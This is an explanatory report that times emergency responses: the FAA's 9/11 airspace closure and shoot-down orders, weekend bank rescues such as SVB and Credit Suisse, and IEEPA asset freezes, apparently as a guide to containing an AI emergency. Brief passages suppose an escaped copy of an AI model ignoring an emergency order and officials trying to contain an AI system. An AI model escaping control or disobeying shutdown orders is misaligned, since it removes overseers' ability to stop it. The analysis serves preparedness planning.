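On 11 September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, cleared the country's airspace of civilian planes about four hours after the first sign of trouble. By comparison, Britain's first lockdown came 83 days after the first public sign of COVID-19.

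### From the first sign to an empty sky

The fullest account of the morning is *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, which draws on tapes from the control centers and the military. The final time in the table comes from *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), which describes the FAA records in the National Archives.

| Time | Event | Minutes since first sign |
|---|---|---|
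| 8:14 | American 11 stops answering air traffic control in Boston | 0 |
| 8:25 | The controller hears a hijacker on the radio | 11 |
| 8:28 | Boston tells the FAA's national command center | 14 |
| 8:46 | American 11 hits the North Tower | 32 |
| 9:03 | United 175 hits the South Tower | 49 |
| 9:25 | The command center bans all takeoffs (a national ground stop) | 71 |
| 9:28 | Hijackers attack the crew of United 93 | 74 |
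| 9:37 | American 77 hits the Pentagon | 83 |
| 9:42 | The command center orders every plane to land | 88 |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes | 109 |
| 12:16 | The sky is clear of commercial and private flights | 242 |

The FAA took two national measures, and they divide into stages as follows.

| Stage | Ground stop (minutes) | Landing order (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14 | 14 |
| Decision | 57 | 74 |
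| Authorization | 0 | 0 |
| Implementation | A few at most | 154 |
| Total | Just over 71 | 242 |

In this section, detection ends when the command center in Herndon, Virginia, which oversees air traffic nationwide, learns of the first hijacking from Boston's air traffic control center. The decision stage was long because, for 35 minutes after Boston's call, officials thought they were dealing with an ordinary hijacking, and the practice then was to get the plane on the ground and negotiate. Just before 8:25 a hijacker had said "We have some planes" over the radio, but the controller couldn't make out the words. Boston staff realized from the tape that he had said "planes" only around the time of the second crash. The order for all planes to land came 39 minutes after that crash.

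Ben Sliney, the command center's national operations manager, told a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004) that he would have shut down more flights, and sooner, if anyone had suggested that a hijacker might be able to fly the plane. In August 2001, the FBI's Minneapolis office had investigated a man with flight training whom it suspected of planning to hijack an airliner. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator at the time, testified that he never received the warning about the man.

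Some of the times are disputed. The FAA's timeline puts the landing order at 9:45 a.m. *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), written that month for the aviation trade publication AIN, gives 2:07 p.m. as the time the last airliner over the mainland landed, which would add almost two hours to the implementation stage.

Whichever of these times is used, the closure stopped none of the four hijackings. The last of the four planes, United 93, took off at 8:42, so even a ground stop at the moment of the first crash would have been too late to hold it. By the time of the landing order, hijackers controlled or had crashed all four. The attack ended 109 minutes after its first sign, less than half the time the government needed to clear the sky. The closure could have protected only against further hijackings, which nobody could rule out that morning.

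Warning pilots to secure their cockpits, a much smaller measure than closing the airspace, might have helped United 93. At 9:07 Boston's air traffic controllers asked the command center to send that warning to planes in the air, but the Commission found no evidence that it did. Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began warning his flights at 9:19. His message reached United 93 about four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the puzzled captain wrote back asking him to confirm it.

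### Why the planes came down

After Sliney gave the order, controllers and pilots brought down about 4,500 aircraft, roughly one every two seconds, without an accident. They could do this because a single agency already directed the traffic and could talk to the pilots by radio. The order went from Herndon to the regional control centers and from there to the cockpits, while airlines repeated it to their crews over company data links. Pilots routinely follow instructions from controllers, so this one needed little explanation. Some airlines had acted before the government did. American Airlines stopped its departures nationwide between 9:05 and 9:10, at least 15 minutes before the FAA's national ban, and United soon followed.

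The people managing the traffic also made the decisions. Right after the second crash, Boston Center stopped all departures in its area, and Mike McCormick, a manager at New York Center, ordered planes out of the airspace over the Northeast, according to ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen*. At 9:25 the command center banned takeoffs nationwide while FAA headquarters executives were still discussing it. At the command center, Sliney was on his first day in the job. His supervisors and specialists were already considering further steps when they learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Without asking headquarters first, he ordered all planes to land.

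The Department of Transportation initially said that at 9:25 its secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered all planes to land. AIN later reported that New York Center had begun stopping traffic almost 20 minutes before that. Belger testified that officials in the department were reaching the same conclusion as Sliney at about the same time, so they might have given the order a little later. Sliney did not have to wait for them, because ground stops were a daily tool for his staff. He described the national stop as an extension of the regional ones they had already imposed. The FAA is not always this quick. In 2019, it took three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the model's second fatal crash.

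The closure was also easier because planes can stop safely by landing, which they have to do anyway. The weather was clear, and most airliners could continue to their destination. Even so, gates at the major airports filled within minutes and planes queued on the taxiways. About 120 flights from overseas diverted to Canada, which took them in before closing its own airspace. Without Canada's help, flights too far across the ocean to turn back could only have gone to the United States.

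The order depended on people being willing to obey it. On 12 September two fighter jets had to escort a small Cessna to the ground in West Virginia, and officials admitted that they could hardly prevent takeoffs from airfields without a control tower. The hijackers ignored air traffic control altogether. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can receive an emergency order and obey it, but an escaped copy of the model would be more likely to ignore the order, as the hijackers did.

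### Legal power and the SCATANA plan

Authorization took no time because the FAA had standing authority over the safety and security of civil aviation. "I believed I had the authority," Sliney testified, explaining that his job was to keep the national airspace running safely. Belger agreed that he had it. The formal notice closing the airports went out at 10:39, almost an hour after planes had begun to land.

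The government also had a plan for clearing aircraft from the sky, the Department of Defense's *Plan for the Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids* (1980), known as SCATANA. Based on existing laws, including the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, it gave the military control over civilian air traffic during an attack. A regional commander would tell the FAA's centers which flights to ground or divert, and could have them switch off the radio beacons that pilots navigate by. The plan took effect automatically once the military declared an air defense emergency. A commander whose region was already under attack did not have to wait for the declaration, and the FAA's centers did not have to authenticate the call. A milder set of rules, called ESCAT, covered less serious emergencies.

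SCATANA also set eight priorities for who could keep flying, beginning with combat aircraft and the president. The FAA's centers were supposed to rehearse their notifications at least every three months and simulate diverting traffic at least twice a year. Their target was to clear all non-essential traffic from an area within 20 minutes. Closing the whole country's airspace on 11 September took more than seven times as long.

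Hardly anyone seems to have used SCATANA, the existing plan for grounding planes, that morning. AIN first reported that key SCATANA procedures had gone into effect without officials invoking the plan by name. It later found that the FAA's actions had mirrored the plan, but that officials at the time were probably unaware it existed. The agency had to retrieve a copy from its archives afterwards, and described the command center's actions as ad hoc. The FAA told The Register (2001) that the navigation beacons had stayed on.

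The SCATANA plan was more useful after the airspace had been cleared. Military, police and firefighting aircraft had to fly again quickly, and controllers needed a way to decide between requests. *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* reports that NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, announced that SCATANA was "not implemented" but that NORAD was using the plan's priority codes to approve flights. The Department of Defense's *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006) updated the arrangements, which were still in the federal regulations in July 2026.

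Officials had grounded civilian traffic before, but never without warning. The United States and Canada cleared their skies for several hours at a time for air defense exercises between 1960 and 1962, and airlines had more than two months' notice of the largest one. In November 1979, NORAD mistook a simulation tape for a real attack and began carrying out SCATANA. Controllers in one region prepared to ground every civilian plane, but NORAD found the mistake and withdrew the order within six minutes.

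### The shoot-down order

Only the military could stop a pilot who refused to land, and a request for its help had to go through many more people. Under the rules for hijackings, a controller told a supervisor, who told FAA headquarters, which asked the Pentagon's command center for a fighter escort. The command center then sought approval from the defense secretary's office before the order went down through NORAD. The escort was supposed to follow five miles behind the hijacked plane and watch it. Only the president or the defense secretary could authorize shooting down an airliner.

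Boston Center skipped most of these steps. Shortly before 8:38 it phoned NORAD's northeastern sector directly, which gave the military about nine minutes before the first crash, the longest warning it had for any of the four planes. Major General Larry Arnold told the sector to launch its fighters, saying "we'll get authorities later". But the hijackers had turned off the transponder, which identifies a plane on radar, so nobody knew where to send the fighters.

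The official route for requesting military help failed almost completely for United 93. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later, the control center in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base itself. The command center replied that people higher up had to make that decision. At 9:49 it asked headquarters about requesting fighters, and an official answered, "Oh, God, I don't know." Headquarters never asked the military for help. NORAD's sector first heard about United 93 at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed.

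Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorized fighters to engage the plane between 10:10 and 10:15, not knowing that it had already crashed. He and President George W. Bush recalled agreeing on this in an earlier call. The Commission found no written record of that call, though the records are incomplete. The authorization reached the sector at 10:31, but its officers did not pass it on because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The NORAD pilots over Washington had orders only to identify aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney wrongly told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the shoot-down order and had already brought down a couple of planes.

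Another group of pilots did get permission to fire. General David Wherley, who commanded the Air National Guard fighters at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, contacted the Secret Service after hearing secondhand that it wanted fighters in the air. Agents relayed instructions that they said came from Cheney, and the fighters that launched from 10:42 onward flew "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. The instructions bypassed the military chain of command, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about them that morning, when two sets of armed fighters were circling Washington under different rules.

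NORAD maintained that it would have stopped United 93 before it reached Washington. The Commission doubted this, estimating that the plane would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the sector received the shootdown authorization.

The case for giving Sliney this freedom does not extend to his counterpart in the air force. At about 10:30 the White House heard that another hijacked plane was only minutes away, and Cheney again gave permission to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter. Earlier, NORAD had sent fighters after American 11, which had already crashed, and had tracked a Delta flight that had not been hijacked. Officials can reverse a mistaken landing order the same afternoon, so there is little reason to reserve that power for the president. Shooting down an airliner is irreversible, and the extra approvals guard against such errors, although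 on 11 September they made the order useless against the one plane it was meant for.

### Reopening the sky

Clearing the sky took two and a half hours, but airlines could not resume normal passenger flights until 11 a.m. on 13 September, about 49 hours after the landing order. Until then, the FAA allowed only emergency and official flights, flights to reposition empty planes, and diverted flights finishing their journeys. Each airport had to meet an 11-point security standard before normal flights could resume there. Fewer than 100 airports had met it that morning, and at least 200 had by mid-afternoon. At 4:30 p.m. about 250 commercial and cargo flights were in the air. The US normally had 40,000 flights a day.

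The FAA allowed the other kinds of flying to resume in stages, and sometimes reversed its decisions. It let crop dusters fly on 14 September, grounded them two days later over fears that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals, and let them fly again on 18 September. Foreign airlines had to show that they met the new security rules before they could return, according to FlightGlobal. A week after the attacks, only 60% of commercial flights were operating. Reagan National Airport, across the river from Washington, stayed closed until 4 October.

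## Weekend bank rescues by central banks and regulators

A bank run starts when many customers fear their bank will fail and try to withdraw their money at once. Nobody can order them to stop, the way Sliney ordered the planes to land. A government can close the banks, as Roosevelt did in 1933, but then companies can't pay their staff. Otherwise it has to give customers a reason to leave their money where it is, such as a loan to the bank, a guarantee or a more trusted owner. This is a kind of mobilization, but much faster than most, because a central bank can create the money it lends by crediting an account. In the crises of 2008 and 2023, governments arranged several such rescues within a few days, usually over a weekend.

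### Fifty-two hours

New York's stock market closes at 4 p.m. on Friday, and Tokyo's opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, when it is still Sunday evening in New York. That gives officials 51 or 52 hours, depending on the season, in which share prices don't move and most large payments have to wait. If a rescue only has to be ready for London's opening, they have about 59 hours.

When the bank Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss officials decided on a Wednesday to find a solution by Sunday evening, before the world's markets reopened, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). AI systems don't close for the weekend as markets do, so officials trying to contain one would not get a similar pause.

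A weekend rescue usually has four steps, which often overlap. Supervisors tell the decision-makers how much cash the bank has and how fast it is leaving. They can do this within hours because banks already send them data. The Swiss National Bank, for instance, had monitored Credit Suisse's cash position daily since June 2022. Officials then look for a buyer that customers trust, because a loan replaces lost cash but may not restore confidence. An emergency loan keeps the bank open until the weekend or makes the deal acceptable to the buyer. Finally, the government and the banks announce the result before Asian markets open. Much of the rescue takes effect with the announcement, because a guarantee can stop a run as soon as depositors believe it.

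### Two American powers

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, normally lends only to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress enacted the section in the 1930s, and the Federal Reserve rarely used it before 2008 (Ball 2018, *The Legal Criteria for Fed Assistance*). It activated the power in 1966 and 1969 to help savings institutions but made no loans (Federal Reserve History, *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*). The most contested condition in 2008 was that borrowers provide "satisfactory collateral", meaning assets the lender could keep if they didn't repay.

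The other power, the systemic risk exception, comes from deposit insurance law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and takes over failed banks. Since 1991 it has had to deal with each failure in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, so customers with larger deposits may lose money. The exception lets the FDIC protect them anyway if the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), using the exception requires the agreement of two thirds of the FDIC's board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president.

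This emergency power requires many approvals, but the officials who give them can all meet on the same afternoon. Most of the checks come after the decision. The Treasury secretary has three days to notify Congress, whose auditors then review the decision. A recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank.

### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

In 2008 the Federal Reserve had to decide whether to rescue two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and the insurer AIG. None of them was an ordinary deposit-taking bank that the FDIC could take over, so section 13(3) was the main power available.

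| Date in 2008 | Firm | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 13 March | Bear Stearns | Warns regulators that it won't have enough cash to open on Friday |
| Friday 14 March | Bear Stearns | Receives a $12.9 billion Federal Reserve loan through the bank JPMorgan Chase |
| Sunday 16 March | Bear Stearns | Agrees to a sale to JPMorgan, which the Federal Reserve supports with up to $30 billion |
| Friday 12 September | Lehman Brothers | Officials call the heads of large banks to the New York Fed |
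| Sunday 14 September | Lehman Brothers | Talks on a sale to the British bank Barclays fail |
| Monday 15 September | Lehman Brothers | Files for bankruptcy before dawn |
| Monday 15 September | AIG | Credit rating agencies downgrade it, so it needs much more cash |
| Tuesday 16 September | AIG | The Federal Reserve agrees to lend it up to $85 billion |

The loan to Bear Stearns kept the firm running for one more day, until the weekend. AIG's rescue took about a day in the middle of the week, so officials can manage without a weekend if they have the power to lend and are willing to use it. These intervals make the response look faster than it was, because they start when each firm ran short of cash, and markets had by then been losing confidence in all three firms for months.

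### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, most of whom had far more than $250,000 in their accounts. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), a review by Congress's auditors, records SVB's last days and the rescue of its depositors almost hour by hour.

| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital |
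| Thursday 9 | Customers ask to withdraw more than $40 billion |
| Thursday 9, evening | The Federal Reserve tells the FDIC that SVB may fail |
| Friday 10, 11:15 a.m. | California closes SVB, and the FDIC takes over |
| Sunday 12, 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve's board meets to recommend the systemic risk exception |
| Sunday 12, 5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board has also recommended it |
| Sunday 12, 5:56 p.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approves it |
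| Sunday 12, 6:15 p.m. | The agencies announce that all depositors are safe |
| Monday 13 | The bank reopens under FDIC control |

About 54 hours passed between the closure and the announcement, allowing for the clock change on Sunday. Counting from Wednesday, detecting the problem took about a day and deciding what to do took almost three. Authorization took less than four and a half hours, from the start of the first board meeting to Yellen's approval, largely because staff had been exchanging drafts of the recommendation since Saturday.

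The run was fast enough to change the timetable. California's order closing the bank put Thursday's withdrawal requests at $42 billion, almost a quarter of the roughly $175 billion that customers had on deposit at the end of 2022. Management expected another $100 billion on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. How long a bank could last, if it could turn everything it owned into cash, is its deposits divided by the daily withdrawals:

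days = D / w

At Thursday's pace of $42 billion in withdrawals a day, SVB's $175 billion in deposits would have lasted just over four days, long enough to reach the weekend. At the pace expected on Friday, they would have lasted less than two days. In practice, SVB couldn't last through Friday because it lacked the collateral to borrow what it needed from the Federal Reserve.

Regulators prefer to close a bank on a Friday evening, but they had to close Silicon Valley Bank while the markets were open. Customers of Signature Bank in New York, which also relied heavily on uninsured deposits, began withdrawing money that day. The state closed Signature on Sunday, and the rescue covered depositors at both banks.

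The search for a buyer was also rushed. SVB had filed its first plan for its failure only in December 2022, and the plan didn't list potential buyers for the whole bank. The FDIC opened the sale on Saturday evening and asked for bids by Sunday afternoon. It received one valid bid, which failed the least-cost test, and two that the bidders' boards had not approved.

Supervisors had been much slower before the run. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco noted in 2018 that SVB's deposits could be volatile, and in August 2022 it started work on an enforcement action. It had not finished the action when SVB failed seven months later.

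On the Sunday, the Federal Reserve also used section 13(3) to set up a program that lent to banks for up to a year against their government bonds, which it valued at face value even if the market price had fallen. By 5 April, banks owed the program $79 billion. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) found that withdrawals from smaller banks slowed in the week after the failures and stabilized in the next, but that it was unclear what would have happened without the rescue. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that officials were too quick to intervene, since the failure of two mid-sized banks was not very dangerous in itself. The FDIC expects the guarantee to cost $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from other banks. The rescue may also have made large depositors less careful about where they put their money.

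### Credit Suisse

On 15 March 2023, the chairman of the Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, publicly ruled out investing more in Credit Suisse. The table combines the parliamentary committee's account of the next five days with daily withdrawal figures from *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator.

| Day in March 2023 | Withdrawals (billion francs) | Response |
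|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 15 | 13.2 | Officials meet at noon and contact UBS, the other big Swiss bank |
| Thursday 16 | 17.1 | The central bank lends 48 billion francs; an emergency ordinance takes effect at 7 p.m. |
| Friday 17 | 10.1 | The central bank lends another 20 billion |
| Saturday 18 | – | UBS agrees in principle to a takeover |
| Sunday 19 | – | Credit Suisse accepts; officials and both banks announce the deal at 7:30 p.m. |

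Credit Suisse's worst day of withdrawals came to about 3% of its total assets, compared with about 20% at SVB. Credit Suisse still needed emergency loans to reach the weekend. Without Friday's loan it would have been insolvent by midday, according to FINMA.

The ordinance, one of the fastest pieces of lawmaking on record, took effect 31 hours after the noon meeting, though the government kept it secret until Sunday. The Swiss constitution lets the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, issue emergency ordinances without parliament. This one allowed the central bank to lend beyond its normal limits, partly with a government guarantee. The guarantees also needed parliament's approval, which a small finance committee could give on behalf of both chambers. The committee approved 109 billion francs in guarantees that Sunday.

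Officials could move this fast because they had started preparing 228 days before the deal, when their joint crisis committee first met about Credit Suisse on 3 August 2022. That autumn they sounded out UBS, rehearsed a restructuring with American and British regulators, and got legal advice that an emergency ordinance was possible. By January, after repeated demands from FINMA, Credit Suisse had assembled the documents a buyer would need. FINMA also had a restructuring order ready to sign in case the takeover fell through.

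Switzerland would have needed less emergency law if it had acted on earlier advice. In 2016, the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setting body, had recommended a government-backed lending facility for failing banks. FINMA and the central bank wanted one by 2018 at the latest, but the government didn't settle the main features of a bill until 2022. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee also found that ministers didn't learn what each option would cost until the day before the deal, and it couldn't establish what they would have done if the banks had refused.

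The speed also left disputes for the courts to settle. As part of the rescue, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of 16.5 billion francs. By December 2023, about 2,500 bondholders had filed 230 appeals.

### What a new law costs in days

Five days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from banks. No existing power allowed spending on that scale, so the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) needed a statute.

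| Date in 2008 | Event | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | The Treasury sends Congress its proposal | 0 |
| 29 September | The House of Representatives rejects the bill | 9 |
| 3 October | The House passes a revised bill, and President Bush signs it | 13 |
| 28 October | The Treasury pays the first capital to banks | 38 |

Authorization alone took 13 days, compared with less than a fifth of a day for SVB's depositors. The 2023 lending program is a closer match for the whole response, because it also supported many banks at once. The Federal Reserve saw the need for it after SVB closed on Friday, and it was in place for Monday's opening. The differences are:

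Authorization: 13 − 0.2 ≈ 13 days

Proposal to effect: 38 − 3 = 35 days

The first figure, 13 days, is the better estimate of the delay caused by lacking standing authority. Much of the remaining delay came after the bill became law, when the Treasury switched from buying assets to buying shares in banks and had to write new terms. Emergency laws can also pass faster, as Britain's Coronavirus Act did in six days. But if SVB's customers had kept requesting withdrawals at Thursday's pace for 13 days, they would have asked for about $546 billion, more than three times what they had on deposit.

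Officials also stretched existing powers rather than relying on TARP alone. The Treasury guaranteed certain money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts, using a fund created in the 1930s to stabilize the dollar. From October, the FDIC used the systemic risk exception to guarantee new bank debt, including that of healthy banks. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress had clearly meant the exception for dealing with failed banks. This approach saved time but gave Congress a reason to narrow the powers afterwards.

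### Could the Federal Reserve have saved Lehman?

Federal Reserve officials have said since the bankruptcy that they had no legal power to save Lehman because it lacked enough collateral for the loan it needed. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), the economist Laurence Ball examined records from two official investigations and concluded that a rescue would have been legal.

Much of the argument is about what Lehman owned. Ball's *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (2018) estimates that the firm needed to borrow $84 billion and had at least $114 billion in assets of a kind the Federal Reserve was already accepting as collateral from investment banks. If that is right, those assets could have been worth 26% less and still covered the loan.

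The records also show that officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but hardly mentioned collateral or legal authority, as Ball (2018) reports in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*. Officials gave these as reasons for not lending only afterwards.

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply on an economics blog, doubts that Lehman was solvent (that its assets exceeded its debts), that the Federal Reserve could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have done much to limit the crisis. Lehman's solvency is hard to settle because nobody could be sure what its property investments would fetch in a panic. But the legal test in 2008 concerned collateral, and Congress added an explicit ban on lending to insolvent borrowers only later, which supports Ball's legal argument. The silence about legal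 authority is weaker evidence. It suggests that the law did not stop officials, but it can't prove that they had the power to lend.

The dispute matters for reaction time because it is about whether officials lacked the authority to rescue Lehman or decided not to use it. If they lacked it, as they say, only Congress could have fixed that in advance. If they had it, as Ball argues, a broader statute might have changed nothing. A condition such as "satisfactory collateral" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it, and within two days of letting Lehman fail, the Federal Reserve found that it could lend to AIG.

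### Narrower powers since 2010

Congress narrowed both powers in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under section 13(3), the Federal Reserve can now lend only through programs open to a broad group of firms, and not to save a particular company from failure. The borrowers must be solvent, and the Treasury secretary must approve each program first. The Federal Reserve (2015) added these limits to its own rules on 30 November 2015, five years after the Act (Labonte and Murphy, 2016). The systemic risk exception now applies only once the FDIC has taken over a failed bank.

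Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, argued that Dodd-Frank had failed to rein in the Federal Reserve, and the House twice passed bills with tighter limits. Janet Yellen, then head of the Federal Reserve, replied that the bills would in effect repeal the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*.

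The 2010 limits have not made broad rescues noticeably slower. In March 2023, Federal Reserve staff documented that their new program met the legal conditions, and the Treasury approved it, within one weekend. But the Federal Reserve can no longer make loans like the ones that saved Bear Stearns and AIG, because each was for a single company. The FDIC can no longer use the exception to support a bank that is still open, as it did for Citigroup in 2008. If a large investment firm or insurer ran out of cash now, officials could lend to the market around it, look for a private buyer, or use a separate Dodd-Frank procedure to take the firm over and wind it up. To keep it open with public money, they would probably have to ask Congress for a new law, which took 13 days in 2008.

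## Sanctions and bans under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the US president freeze someone's money. This is simpler than rescuing a bank, which requires officials to settle how much to lend, on what terms and against which assets. In a freeze, the banks that hold the money only have to stop paying it out. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter used IEEPA to freeze Iran's assets less than four hours after the news that prompted him to act. Other IEEPA orders have been far slower. A judge stopped one before it took effect, and another had led only to a proposed rule three years later.

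Congress passed the Act to limit presidents' emergency economic powers. Presidents had been relying on the 1917 law behind Roosevelt's bank holiday. Congress had expanded that law in the 1930s to let a president declare an emergency in peacetime and control domestic as well as foreign transactions. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) explain in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a report for Congress, that the new Act gave no power over purely domestic transactions and required a separate declaration of emergency for each independent use.

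### From declaration to frozen account

The president must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. An executive order sets out what is forbidden, and the same order can declare the emergency.

A typical order blocks any property of its targets that is in the United States, arrives there later, or is held by an American elsewhere, even if existing contracts require otherwise. President Bill Clinton's 1995 order against Colombian drug traffickers named some targets in an annex and let the Treasury secretary add more after consulting two other departments. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes these additions, called designations, on a list that banks check their customers and payments against. A designation binds banks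 as soon as it is public. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, so banks have a strong reason to check quickly.

The slow part comes after the order is issued, when the Treasury has to write regulations that define the order's terms and issue licenses for dealings it wants to allow, such as winding up a contract.

Presidents often issue later IEEPA orders without declaring a new emergency. In November 1979, government lawyers advised that Carter could base a second order on the emergency he had already declared, without immediately reporting to Congress. Since 1990, presidents have issued roughly 4.5 IEEPA orders a year and declared 1.5 new emergencies a year. Casey and colleagues count 77 declared emergencies that invoked IEEPA through September 2025, 46 of them still in force.

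### The Iranian freeze of 1979

Demonstrators seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. The Justice Department's account of the crisis, which takes its times for the morning of the freeze from a magazine report, gives this sequence:

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | Within hours of the seizure, the attorney general asks for urgent legal advice |
| 7 November | Lawyers advise that Carter can freeze Iranian assets if he declares an emergency |
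| 11 November | They set out the steps for issuing a lawful order immediately |
| 14 November, 4:45 a.m. | A Treasury officer reads a news agency report that Iran is about to withdraw its money from American banks |
| 5:45 a.m. | Treasury Secretary William Miller wakes Carter and recommends signing |
| 8:00 a.m. | Carter signs the order |

A later executive order in the National Archives treats 8:10 a.m. as the moment the freeze began. Miller's staff therefore spent an hour checking that the money was still there and reaching the president, Carter signed two and a quarter hours later, and the order took effect within another ten minutes:

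T = 60 + 135 + 10 = 205 minutes

This total excludes most of the legal work, because officials had started drafting the order several days before the news arrived. Carter then needed only to decide. Measured from the seizure of the embassy, the freeze took ten days.

The right figure depends on which danger the freeze was meant to address. Euromoney's *Why did Chase move so fast?* reports that Miller told reporters that morning that Carter had acted purely because of the planned withdrawal. But Carter's report to Congress the same day gave two purposes, freeing the hostages and protecting American claims against Iran. If the freeze was a response to the withdrawal, 205 minutes is a fair measurement and a very short minimum time for an asset freeze. That minimum applies only to governments that have a draft ready.

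### Faster and slower orders

The time between an order and its first effect varies far more than the time it takes to sign one.

| Measure | Ordered | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze of Iranian assets | 14 November 1979 | 14 November 1979 | 10 minutes |
| Ban on dealings with Russia's central bank | 28 February 2022 | 28 February 2022 | None |
| 10% tariff on most imports | 2 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 3 days |
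| Tariffs on Canada and Mexico | 1 February 2025 | 4 March 2025 | 31 days |
| Ban on TikTok downloads | 6 August 2020 | Never | – |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | 19 January 2021 | Only proposed by January 2024 | Over 3 years |

The United States imposed sanctions on Russia in steps over one week in February 2022. On 21 February, President Vladimir Putin recognized two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent states, and President Joe Biden banned American trade and investment there the same day. The Treasury froze the assets of two Russian state banks on 22 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the Treasury froze the assets of VTB, a larger bank, that day. On Saturday 26 February, the United States and its allies announced that they would restrict the use of reserves by Russia's central bank. The American ban took effect on Monday 28 February, four days after the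 invasion.

A lack of legal authority caused none of this delay. The Brennan Center's list dates the main Russia emergency to 15 April 2021, ten months before the invasion. Officials had also been preparing sanctions for months while Russian troops gathered at the border. They held back the harshest measures partly in the hope of deterring an attack, and they wanted to act together with Europe, where Russia kept much of its money. The same wish to act jointly would probably slow a response to any danger that crosses borders.

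TikTok, a video app with a Chinese owner, had more time to defend itself. President Donald Trump's order of 6 August 2020 relied on an emergency he had declared in 2019 over foreign threats to communications technology. It gave the Commerce Department 45 days to specify what the order banned. The department planned to stop new downloads on 20 September, then postponed the ban by a week while the companies discussed a sale. A federal judge blocked it on 27 September, hours before it would have taken effect. A second judge stopped the remaining restrictions in October, and Biden withdrew the order in 2021. Congress passed a separate law in April 2024 requiring the owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

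The cloud order was slow for a different reason. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The order gave the department 180 days to propose the rules. The department took 1,105 days, publishing its proposal on 29 January 2024. It already had the legal power, because the underlying emergency over foreign hacking had been in force since 2015. But it had to design an identity check that would work for a whole industry, and then ask the public for comments. An IEEPA order is therefore fast if it specifies what people must stop doing, since this requires no such design work, but may be as slow as ordinary regulation if it leaves the specifics to a later rule.

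### When behavior changes

The Iranian freeze kept the money in place from the first morning, before anyone knew how much there was. Carswell, in *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience*, writes that the Treasury first estimated more than $8 billion. A census completed eight months later found over $11 billion, and interest eventually brought the total above $12 billion. Throughout the crisis, the Treasury published regulations and interpretations for the hundreds of banks and companies involved.

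The freeze also covered $5.6 billion that Iran kept in overseas branches of ten American banks. Nearly all international dollar payments cleared through New York, so American officials could stop the money there even if the account was in London. They had less control over other currencies. The original order also froze accounts in French francs, for example, but the United States released them after foreign governments objected. In an earlier dispute, a French court had ordered a French subsidiary of an American company to honor a contract that Washington had forbidden. Iran sued the banks in London within weeks of the freeze, but the hostage settlement ended the case before the court could decide whether the freeze was valid there.

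American exports to Iran nearly stopped months before Carter banned most of them on 7 April 1980, because dockworkers refused to load cargo for Iran after the hostages were taken. Iran got around the bans by paying middlemen very high prices for what it needed most. Carswell thinks the export sanctions began to have a real effect only towards the end of 1980, when Iran was also fighting Iraq. Iran released the hostages on 20 January 1981, 14 months after the asset freeze.

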